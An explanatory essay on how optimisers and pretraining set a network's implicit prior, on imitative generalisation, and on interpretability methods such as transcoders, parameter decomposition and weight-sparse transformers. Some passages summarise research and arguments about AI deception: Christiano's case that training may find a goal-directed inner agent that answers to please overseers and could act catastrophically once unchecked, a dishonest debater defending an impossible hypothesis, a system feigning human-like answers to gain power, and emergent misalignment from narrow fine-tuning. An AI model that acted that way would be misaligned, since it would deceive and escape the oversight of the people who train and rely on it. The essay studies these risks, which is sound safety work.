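When either of two features is enough to give the right answer, the choice of optimiser can determine which one a network uses. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used. They trained networks with each optimiser on the same images of handwritten digits, to which they had added a bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. To see which feature each network relied on, they tested it on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the one drawn. The network trained with SGD relied more on the drawing, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

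Their explanation is that SGD learns features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon rescales its updates so that the network learns all the features at about the same rate. SGD isn't safer in general, because when the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, and Muon then did better than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel.

Another of their experiments had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of source and output. With SGD, it learned a common rule that also worked for the other 35. With a simplified version of Muon, it also fitted the 14 pairings perfectly, but it memorised them and failed on the rest.

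The same thing happens outside these toy networks, in a practical task. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four types of network with three optimisers to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate. In one test, the optimisers started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two optimisers' predictions differed by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs with either one, though the size of their errors hardly differed. Portfolios based on the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns, but the amount of trading they required differed by up to 58%. Share prices are very noisy, and a simple linear formula had the lowest error of all, so the data left the choice of function unusually open and more of it depended on the prior.

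In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. In one of their small experiments, a network that learned three versions of a digit task in turn forgot less when trained with the optimiser Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW. Designers can push the implicit prior in a chosen direction through their choice of optimiser, without being able to read what the network learns.

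### Knowing a tendency and reading a hypothesis

Dragutinović and colleagues could check whether a network relied on the extra pixel because they had put it there. A tester who didn't suspect it would have had to consider 784 pixels and more than 300,000 pairs of pixels. A written rule that mentioned the bright pixel would reveal the problem to a reader who had never thought of it.

We can know a prior's statistics quite precisely and still be unable to read the prior itself. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave language models random strings of letters and asked how far each had been shifted along the alphabet. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model consistently favoured some shifts over others, and different models favoured different ones. The researchers stress that the prior they calculate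 from a model's answers summarises its behaviour, and they don't assume that the model stores any such object.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned language models to show a behaviour, such as giving unsafe answers, in one subject area, and measured how often it appeared there and in other areas. After a standard rescaling, the two rates lay close to a straight line that was similar across model families and sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Fine-tuning only the later layers made the line for unsafe behaviour shallower, so the behaviour spread less. A developer could use the line to estimate how often a behaviour will appear in other areas, but it doesn't show what the model has learned from its training or which conversations will bring the behaviour out.

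The unrestricted neural baseline is used after training without anyone first scoring its hypothesis. The two-weight model is small enough to read. Suppose its second input measured the brightness of a photograph's background. Anyone who knew this could reject the solution that gives that input a weight of 3.4 before using the model, even though the solution fits the data perfectly. Nobody can do the same with billions of weights without interpretability tools good enough to translate them. Test data can also expose a bad rule, but only if they include cases where the bad rule and the good one give different answers. In imitative generalisation, the questions in D* may be the first such cases.

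People also can't see which assumption a network will apply to new cases. For example, if sales have grown by 3% a year for ten years, a forecaster could assume that growth will continue or that the market is nearly saturated. Both assumptions may fit the ten years well. A readable z would have to specify which one it used, and people could dispute that assumption before the forecast turned out right or wrong.

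Asking a network to explain its predictions doesn't make up for being unable to read its weights. Training could reward accurate predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but the explanation still wouldn't have to match the calculation that produced the prediction. Under imitative generalisation, people have to make their predictions from the text z, so a z that leaves out the real reason for an answer scores badly. This ties z to the predictions, although readers could still misunderstand it.

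### The "better priors" argument

Christiano set out his reasons for treating the wrong prior as a safety problem in a companion essay to *Learning the prior*, also from 2020:

1. A large network can represent almost any pattern, so its prior is very broad. With unlimited data, any two sufficiently broad priors lead to the same predictions. With limited data they may not.
2. A broad prior contains good theories of the world in two forms. One is a direct description of the world. The other is a description of a reasoner that has a better prior and can work out the theory for itself.
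3. The indirect form can be simpler. Christiano imagines a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times. Suppose a program would take 1,000 characters in a normal language, and so 10,000 in this one. If an interpreter for the normal language takes 200 characters, it is shorter to write the interpreter (2,000 characters) and then the program (1,000).
4. An agent with time to think can improve its prior before it sees any data. For instance, it can ignore all possible worlds in which nobody exists to ask the question.
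5. If describing such an agent takes less than its better prior saves, training will tend to find the agent.
6. The simplest agents of this kind pursue goals, and many different goals would give an agent a reason to predict well during training.

If this is right, two dangers follow. First, an agent whose real goal has nothing to do with prediction might do something catastrophic once people can no longer check its answers. Second, on questions that people can't check in the first place, training may favour giving the answer that will look best to the overseers, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains may be a simpler policy than giving the true one. Systems that serve people's real interests may be at a disadvantage, because they need true answers to such questions and systems with simpler goals may not. Christiano's remedy is to give the original learner a prior so good that no agent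 inside it could do better with its own.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. Networks can certainly hold a second prior inside their weights. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes networks that learned through meta-training (training on many related tasks) to behave as if they had a particular Bayesian prior. But those networks needed no goals of their own. There is less support for the claim that training will find an agent because an agent has a short description. The results on parity show that gradient descent can fail to find rules with very short descriptions, so a short description isn't enough. Mingard and colleagues' measurements don't settle this either, because functions of seven bits are far too small to contain an agent. An unfinished draft, *How likely are malign priors over objectives?*, examines five documents that bear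 on whether training leads to harmful goals and finds the arguments inconclusive. Christiano himself is unsure how serious the problems are in practice, but thinks there is a reasonable chance that they will matter.

### Objections to using a human prior

The networks that imitate people in Barnes's procedure have strange priors too. Christiano replies that these networks only handle cases like those they trained on. This protects average accuracy but does not rule out rare failures, and he accepts that an image classifier made this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to fool it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that "like those they trained on" is an idealisation, because a network might be able to tell from events in the world that its training is over. It quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who pointed out that rewarding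 a system for generalising as people do doesn't guarantee that it will. The system could give human-like answers only because this helps it to gain power.

Another objection is that people can't judge a very large z. If z contains 1,000 independent statements and a labeller is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.004%. If any statement is certainly false, that probability is zero. Comparing two versions of z avoids some of this difficulty. If they differ in one statement, the other 999 mostly cancel out, and the labeller only has to judge the change.

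But the effect of a change may depend on many other statements. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, considers a z that is a language model able to produce any number of statements. Through a series of tiny rewordings, it could get from a sentence about huskies looking like wolves to one about tomatoes being red. Each sentence would overlap in meaning with a huge number of others, so a labeller couldn't check a small group of related statements separately from the rest.

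AI assistants could help by finding the statements that matter. In a debate, for example, two AI systems would argue about whether z is plausible, citing only short passages from it, and a person would decide who was right. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show how this could go wrong. Any two of the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If "the roll is 2 or 3" replaces the last statement, any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can't be true at once. A judge who looks at two statements at a time can't tell these cases apart, so a dishonest debater could use the pairs to defend an impossible z. Similar examples exist for larger groups of statements. Shah and Irving agree that the method needs a better account of when such arguments fail. *Notes on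 Learning the Prior* leaves open whether to keep working on this or to concentrate on reading the weights of ordinary networks.

Human priors may also be worse than the network's on some tasks. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people tend to prefer the simpler of two explanations even when this leads to worse decisions, while certain artificial networks did not persist with that preference. Supporters of imitative generalisation reply that people who think a network's prior is better can choose to use it. They can, but z would then amount to the instruction that worried Barnes, which is for the labeller to copy a network.

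Shah has suggested that other safety methods might make a human prior unnecessary. Any serious approach to AI safety needs a way to prevent systems from pursuing hidden goals, and a method that did this might also remove the dangers of a bad prior. Developers could then keep the ordinary prior and skip the search for z. They still couldn't read the assumptions behind an ordinary forecast, but they might accept that for many uses.

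### The prior after pretraining

Pretraining a language model on human text changes the prior because fine-tuning then starts from weights that already contain a great deal about how people write and think. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* notes that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from networks trained from scratch.

Some of these biases resemble human ones. Ellis's system needed a language model's prior, along with some tuning, to match people's judgements in the Number Game. A few human-like biases may arise without pretraining. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) cites experiments in which language models learned English more easily than any of the artificial variants tested, which were designed to be impossible human languages. The paper doesn't claim that the models share all human biases.

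Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples tests the prior more directly, because the examples leave most behaviour unspecified and the prior determines the rest. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics, and its views on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction.

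Both results make sense as inferences about who would write such text. The old bird names mostly appear in old books, and people's opinions on economics tend to correlate with their opinions on crime. But a person asked to use old bird names would not conclude that the telegraph was new. Pretraining may therefore have given models a prior closer to a reader's expectations about authors than to the human beliefs about the world that Christiano's proposal requires.

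People also find it hard to predict what this prior will do. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this. To keep the misbehaviour within the narrow area, the researchers had to penalise changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to misbehaving generally. They found that the general solution had a lower loss and was less sensitive to small changes in the weights, which helps explain why training favours it, but they could measure this only once they had both solutions to compare. Betley and colleagues also distinguish explaining their results afterwards from predicting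 how a model will generalise.

Narrow fine-tuning may exaggerate the problem. *Narrow finetuning is different* points out that narrow fine-tuning leaves most of a model's behaviour out of the loss, whereas AI companies train their leading models on a wide mixture of tasks. A wide mixture leaves less for the prior to determine. But it can't include correct answers to questions about the coming years, which are the questions in Christiano's original example of D*.

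## What does it cost to make weights readable?

At present, researchers who want readable weights have to give up either completeness or efficiency. If they train a network normally and interpret it afterwards, training takes no extra computing, but their accounts reproduce only part of what the network does. If they constrain training to make the network simpler, they can explain some behaviours almost completely, but the network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Barnes and Christiano have each suggested a form for z that would keep the gradient and still let people judge the result, but both ideas are still proposals.

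### Interpreting a network after training

Superposition makes most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually start by looking for units that are easier to interpret. One tool, the sparse autoencoder (or feature dictionary), is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. People or language models then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

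*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder of up to 10 million features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

To explain a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The output then exactly matches the original model's, but part of it comes from unexplained corrections. They then graph which features influenced which, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

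In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects which words the model attends to. Their method copies these attention patterns from the model without explaining them.

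A replacement can also produce the right output through the wrong steps. Suppose the original model computes B from A, and then C from B. A feature in this kind of transcoder can write to every later layer, so one feature could read A and write both B and C directly. That uses fewer active features, which the training rewards. The replacement would then imply that C survives when B is removed, but in the original model it wouldn't. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such errors by changing features and observing the effects, which generally agreed with their graphs but sometimes deviated.

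A feature dictionary can reproduce a layer's activity well with mostly the wrong units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) showed this in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Each layer's output was therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that a feature dictionary is meant to find. They gave the dictionary the correct numbers of total and active entries. It reproduced the layer's output with an error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine between a true vector and the closest entry was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. For a transcoder, the average was 0.709.

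Tracing circuits may not require a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights directly, rather than its activity as feature dictionaries do. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split each weight matrix, except those that convert tokens to numbers and back, into a sum of simple matrices, or parts. Each part responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. Training pushes the parts to add up to the original weights while keeping the number needed for each token as small as possible. The decomposition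 used about 10,000 parts overall and 205 for a typical token.

To measure how much this captures, the researchers asked how far through its own training the original model had been when it predicted text equally well:

| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
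| Only the needed parts | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last row is closest to what a person would read. With only the parts marked as needed, the model predicts about as well as it did after a tenth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a similar figure, 10%, for GPT-4 when a dictionary of 16 million features replaced just one of its layers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the last stretch of training may have improved one model more than the other.

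A decomposition can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly even if its parts aren't real. One could, for example, invent a separate part for every text in the dataset, each designed to give the right output for that text alone, which would explain nothing about the model. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that switching the unneeded parts on or off, in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. Their decomposition passes this test only partly. A search for the most harmful combination produced a divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Requiring complete resistance to such a search may be too strict, since the search can exploit random noise in idle parts, but the researchers think much more resistance is achievable.

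This weakness affects the explanations that people find easiest to read. In one case study, the model had to close an angle bracket in a piece of mathematics. An explanation with 14 parts gave the right answer, but failed completely when the search procedure could switch other parts back on. For a closely related prediction, an explanation that allowed for this needed 162 parts.

The researchers also tested their understanding by editing the model. They found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but an adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen this task because a few parts of the model seemed to deal only with emoticons. In a post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026),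 the team describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. The paper is more cautious and lists scaling as future work.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, started from the other end. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code in a way that leaves most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Each training step works as follows:

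1. Compute the gradient for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. Update all the weights with AdamW.
3. In each matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero.

A zero weight can become non-zero again if its update is big enough to place it among the largest weights. The number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end.

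To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected neurons and channels, that could still do the task well with everything outside it fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

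The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the position that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The circuit uses nine of these components' 41 connections to the rest of the network. Understanding a circuit like this took a researcher about a day.

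Reading a circuit can reveal faults that nobody has seen in the model's behaviour. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. In imitative generalisation, a labeller who could read a rule like this would have good reason to give it a lower score before anyone used it.

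Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, 99.9% of the work in an ordinary matrix multiplication is multiplying by zero. Skipping the zeros means giving up the chip's matrix units, which on an H100 GPU perform about 16 times as many operations a second as the rest of the chip. In the team's tests, skipping them was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. Training requires further computing because the optimiser needs the gradient for every weight to decide which ones to keep.

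Better software could reduce the overhead, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to disappear. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring, since any weight might have to reach any arithmetic unit. A post about the same work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says the method comes at "a terrible cost" in training. The benefit is that researchers can be sure the connections they don't see are absent.

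When the researchers made a model wider without adding non-zero weights, it became both more capable and easier to read, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes larger models, with about 416 million weights, trained to choose steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, which leaves at least about 42 million non-zero weights.

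### How much of a sparse network can people read?

The circuits that Gao and colleagues describe cover chosen tasks, so they don't show how much of the whole network is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured this one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

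| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no rule that explains when they matter. Where a rule exists, it doesn't explain what the weight contributes. In the sparse models, weights with large effects were easier to explain than average.

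The circuits themselves can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method on small models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then gave the search for circuits a nonsense task. After "when rita went to the woods," the correct word was supposed to be "when", and after the same phrase with a male name it was supposed to be "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to contain one. (The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.)

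A second experiment closely resembles the husky problem. The model had to supply the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In every sentence used to find the circuit, the two people had different genders, so the rule "use the opposite gender to the second name" worked just as well. The full model still chose correctly 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the right rule. But many of the 77 successful searches produced a circuit that followed the wrong rule. A method for reading weights also searches for a hypothesis that fits some data, so it too needs a prior or more varied data.

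Drori replaced the removed nodes with zeros instead of their average values, and he thinks this may have made his circuits less faithful. He attributes the problem to his method of extracting circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. One reader of his post suggested fixing it as Bushnaq and colleagues do, by using a search procedure to choose which discarded nodes to switch back on.

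### Cheaper constraints

Limiting how many neurons are active at once reduces a model's performance less than limiting the connections between them. Korznikov and colleagues' model for children's stories predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with an eighth as many feed-forward neurons. Given short descriptions of this model's neurons, a language model could tell which texts would activate them with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's neurons and 50% for guessing. Across 35 small models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raised the loss, and offsetting the increase would take layers about 2.3 times as wide. However, these models have only five layers, and each neuron still connects to all the channels around it.

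Developers could also simplify a model after training it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse and is meant to preserve its performance. The sparse model's circuits overlap with the original's more than they would by chance, but only to a limited extent. The simplified model therefore works partly differently, so reading it is misleading unless developers use it in place of the original.

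To link the two kinds of model more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model next to an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one to the other. They found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. When they changed it and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, because a sparse copy of a leading model would take far too much compute to train.

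### A network with written annotations

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes instead proposes making z a network with notes on what its parts do. For example, the notes might label neuron 327 as a detector of dogs' ears and the last neuron as a detector of huskies. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together, and both terms of the score would apply to the annotated network, which people can run as well as read.

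This design keeps much of the speed of ordinary training. The search can start from a network already trained on D in the usual way, and it can use gradients to adjust the weights, though not the notes. The notes can be much shorter than a full guidebook, because some parts can remain unexplained. The blind labeller in Barnes's earlier example could run the network, learn that the detectors for floppy ears and a tail are active, and reason from there, instead of having to find edges pixel by pixel.

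It is hard to ensure that the notes are true. Every husky in D stands on snow, so a snow detector labelled "husky detector" predicts the answers in D perfectly. Barnes hopes to catch the false label through the prior. A person who sees that a snow detector makes the husky detector fire, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, can reject the arrangement as implausible.

But this only works if the note on the snow detector is honest. Suppose it has the label "fluffy coat detector". A fluffy coat is a good reason to answer "husky", so the network now looks sensible. To expose the false label, labellers can run the neuron on photographs of empty snowy fields. They don't need to know any breeds to see that these contain no fluffy coats. Suppose a real coat detector would fire by mistake on 5% of such photographs, and this neuron fires on ten out of ten. If the mistakes are independent, that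 is 0.05¹⁰ times as likely as it would be with an honest label, which lowers the log prior by about 30. Using the earlier assumption that snow is a thousand times less plausible than the dog's appearance as a sign of a husky, the candidates compare like this:

| What the network uses | What the notes claim | Log prior, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Coat, ears and tail | Coat, ears and tail | 0 |
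| Snow | Snow | −6.9 |
| Snow | Fluffy coat, before the test | 0 |
| Snow | Fluffy coat, after the test | −30 |

All four fit D equally well. The test makes the false label the worst candidate, so the search should go back to the dog's appearance.

However, a search that optimises the weights against this test could produce a neuron that responds to snow only when there is also an animal in the picture. That neuron would pass, because it would not respond to the empty fields. Photographs of short-haired dogs on snow would show that it still responds to snow, but the search might then find another way to pass. The labellers, or the networks that imitate them, would have to keep inventing tests during the search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method could automate part of this work, since it checks each description on new text and discards those that fail.

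Barnes says it isn't clear what annotations would let a person understand a network well enough to use all its knowledge or judge its plausibility. Later measurements suggest that this is still far off. If each annotation had to explain one weight, reliable annotations would cover 0.4% of Pythia-70m's weights. Larger units are easier to label, as Bushnaq and colleagues' parts show, but the annotations then describe a model that predicts much less well.

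Barnes also compares imitative generalisation with Microscope AI, a proposal in which people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without ever running the network on real tasks. Both need a readable object that holds everything the network knows. Microscope AI extracts this object after training, while imitative generalisation searches for it directly. Barnes reports that the OpenAI team who built a tool for browsing the neurons of image classifiers learned a lot about dog breeds from it.

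### A compact code that unfolds into text

Christiano's original proposal goes further and makes z a list of numbers that nobody reads. He expected that writing out complex beliefs might take trillions of words, so a second network would store the text implicitly and produce any passage on request. Producing the words in a single sequence would probably be too hard, so he suggested a tree. The network first gives a summary, then expands any part of it into slightly more detailed passages, and so on until a passage is simple enough to read. A trillion words make a billion passages of 1,000 words. If each passage expands into ten others, a reader can reach any detail from the summary in nine steps.

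The numbers in z determine which text the second network produces. People would propose hypotheses, with AI help if necessary, and that network would learn to imitate their proposals. The two networks that imitate people's judgements of plausibility and of answers would take z directly as input. Every step from z to the score is then a calculation on continuous numbers, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for z. This avoids the main disadvantage of searching through sentences. Christiano thought it quite plausible that searching over values of z would be easier than searching over a network's weights.

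The drawback is that people now depend on the second network to know what z contains. They can check that a detailed passage agrees with its summary, or that two routes to the same fact give the same answer. They can't check directly that the predictions use only what the text states, because the predicting network works from the numbers in z. Its training is supposed to guarantee this by comparing its output with what people conclude from the text. But gradient search on a network's input is also the standard way to make adversarial examples, so it could find codes that the two judging networks score highly and people would not. People would have to correct this by making new judgements during the search, as in Barnes's procedure.

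A short list of numbers also can't hold everything that can be learned from billions of examples, even if it expands into a long text. The second network is trained on people's proposals and never on the answers in D, so z has to contain whatever can be learned from D beyond those proposals. This fits Christiano's later conclusion that a competitive z would have to be about as large as the weights of an ordinary network. At that size, searching for z may no longer be much easier than ordinary training.

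### Does symbolic form make a model readable?

Instead of using weights, some researchers would search for programs or for models built from logic and probability, which they expect to be easier to read because they consist of separate statements with definite meanings. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that symbolic form alone doesn't make a model readable. A learned model might contain the rule "if x₁₇ is true, x₄₀₂ is true with probability 0.8". Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but the rule is no more informative than a weight until someone works out what x₁₇ stands for. In a hand-written model, the variable might be named "rain", and most of the readability comes from that name.

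Supporters of symbolic models reply that people already use and maintain very large ones, such as the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the world. Perhaps no single person understands all of such a system, but engineers can find and change the part that matters for a given question. These examples are good evidence that a model can be simple enough to read and still be useful.

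The simulators are weaker evidence about models that a search produces. People chose and named the simulators' parts before writing the code, and they already understood the subjects fairly well. One critic in the same debate accepts that a program for recognising handwritten characters can be readable, but doubts that this would hold for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Such a model would need to include everything from the usual colour of tyres to a mathematician's sense of which inequality to try next, and it is hard to see what to call the variables for that sense.

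A language model can supply names, as it could for the Python programs in Ellis's system. But these names are annotations and can be wrong in the same way as the label on the snow detector. For example, a function called `has_fluffy_coat` could still count white pixels. With a program, a reader can at least check what the function does by looking at its code, if it is short and doesn't call a neural network.
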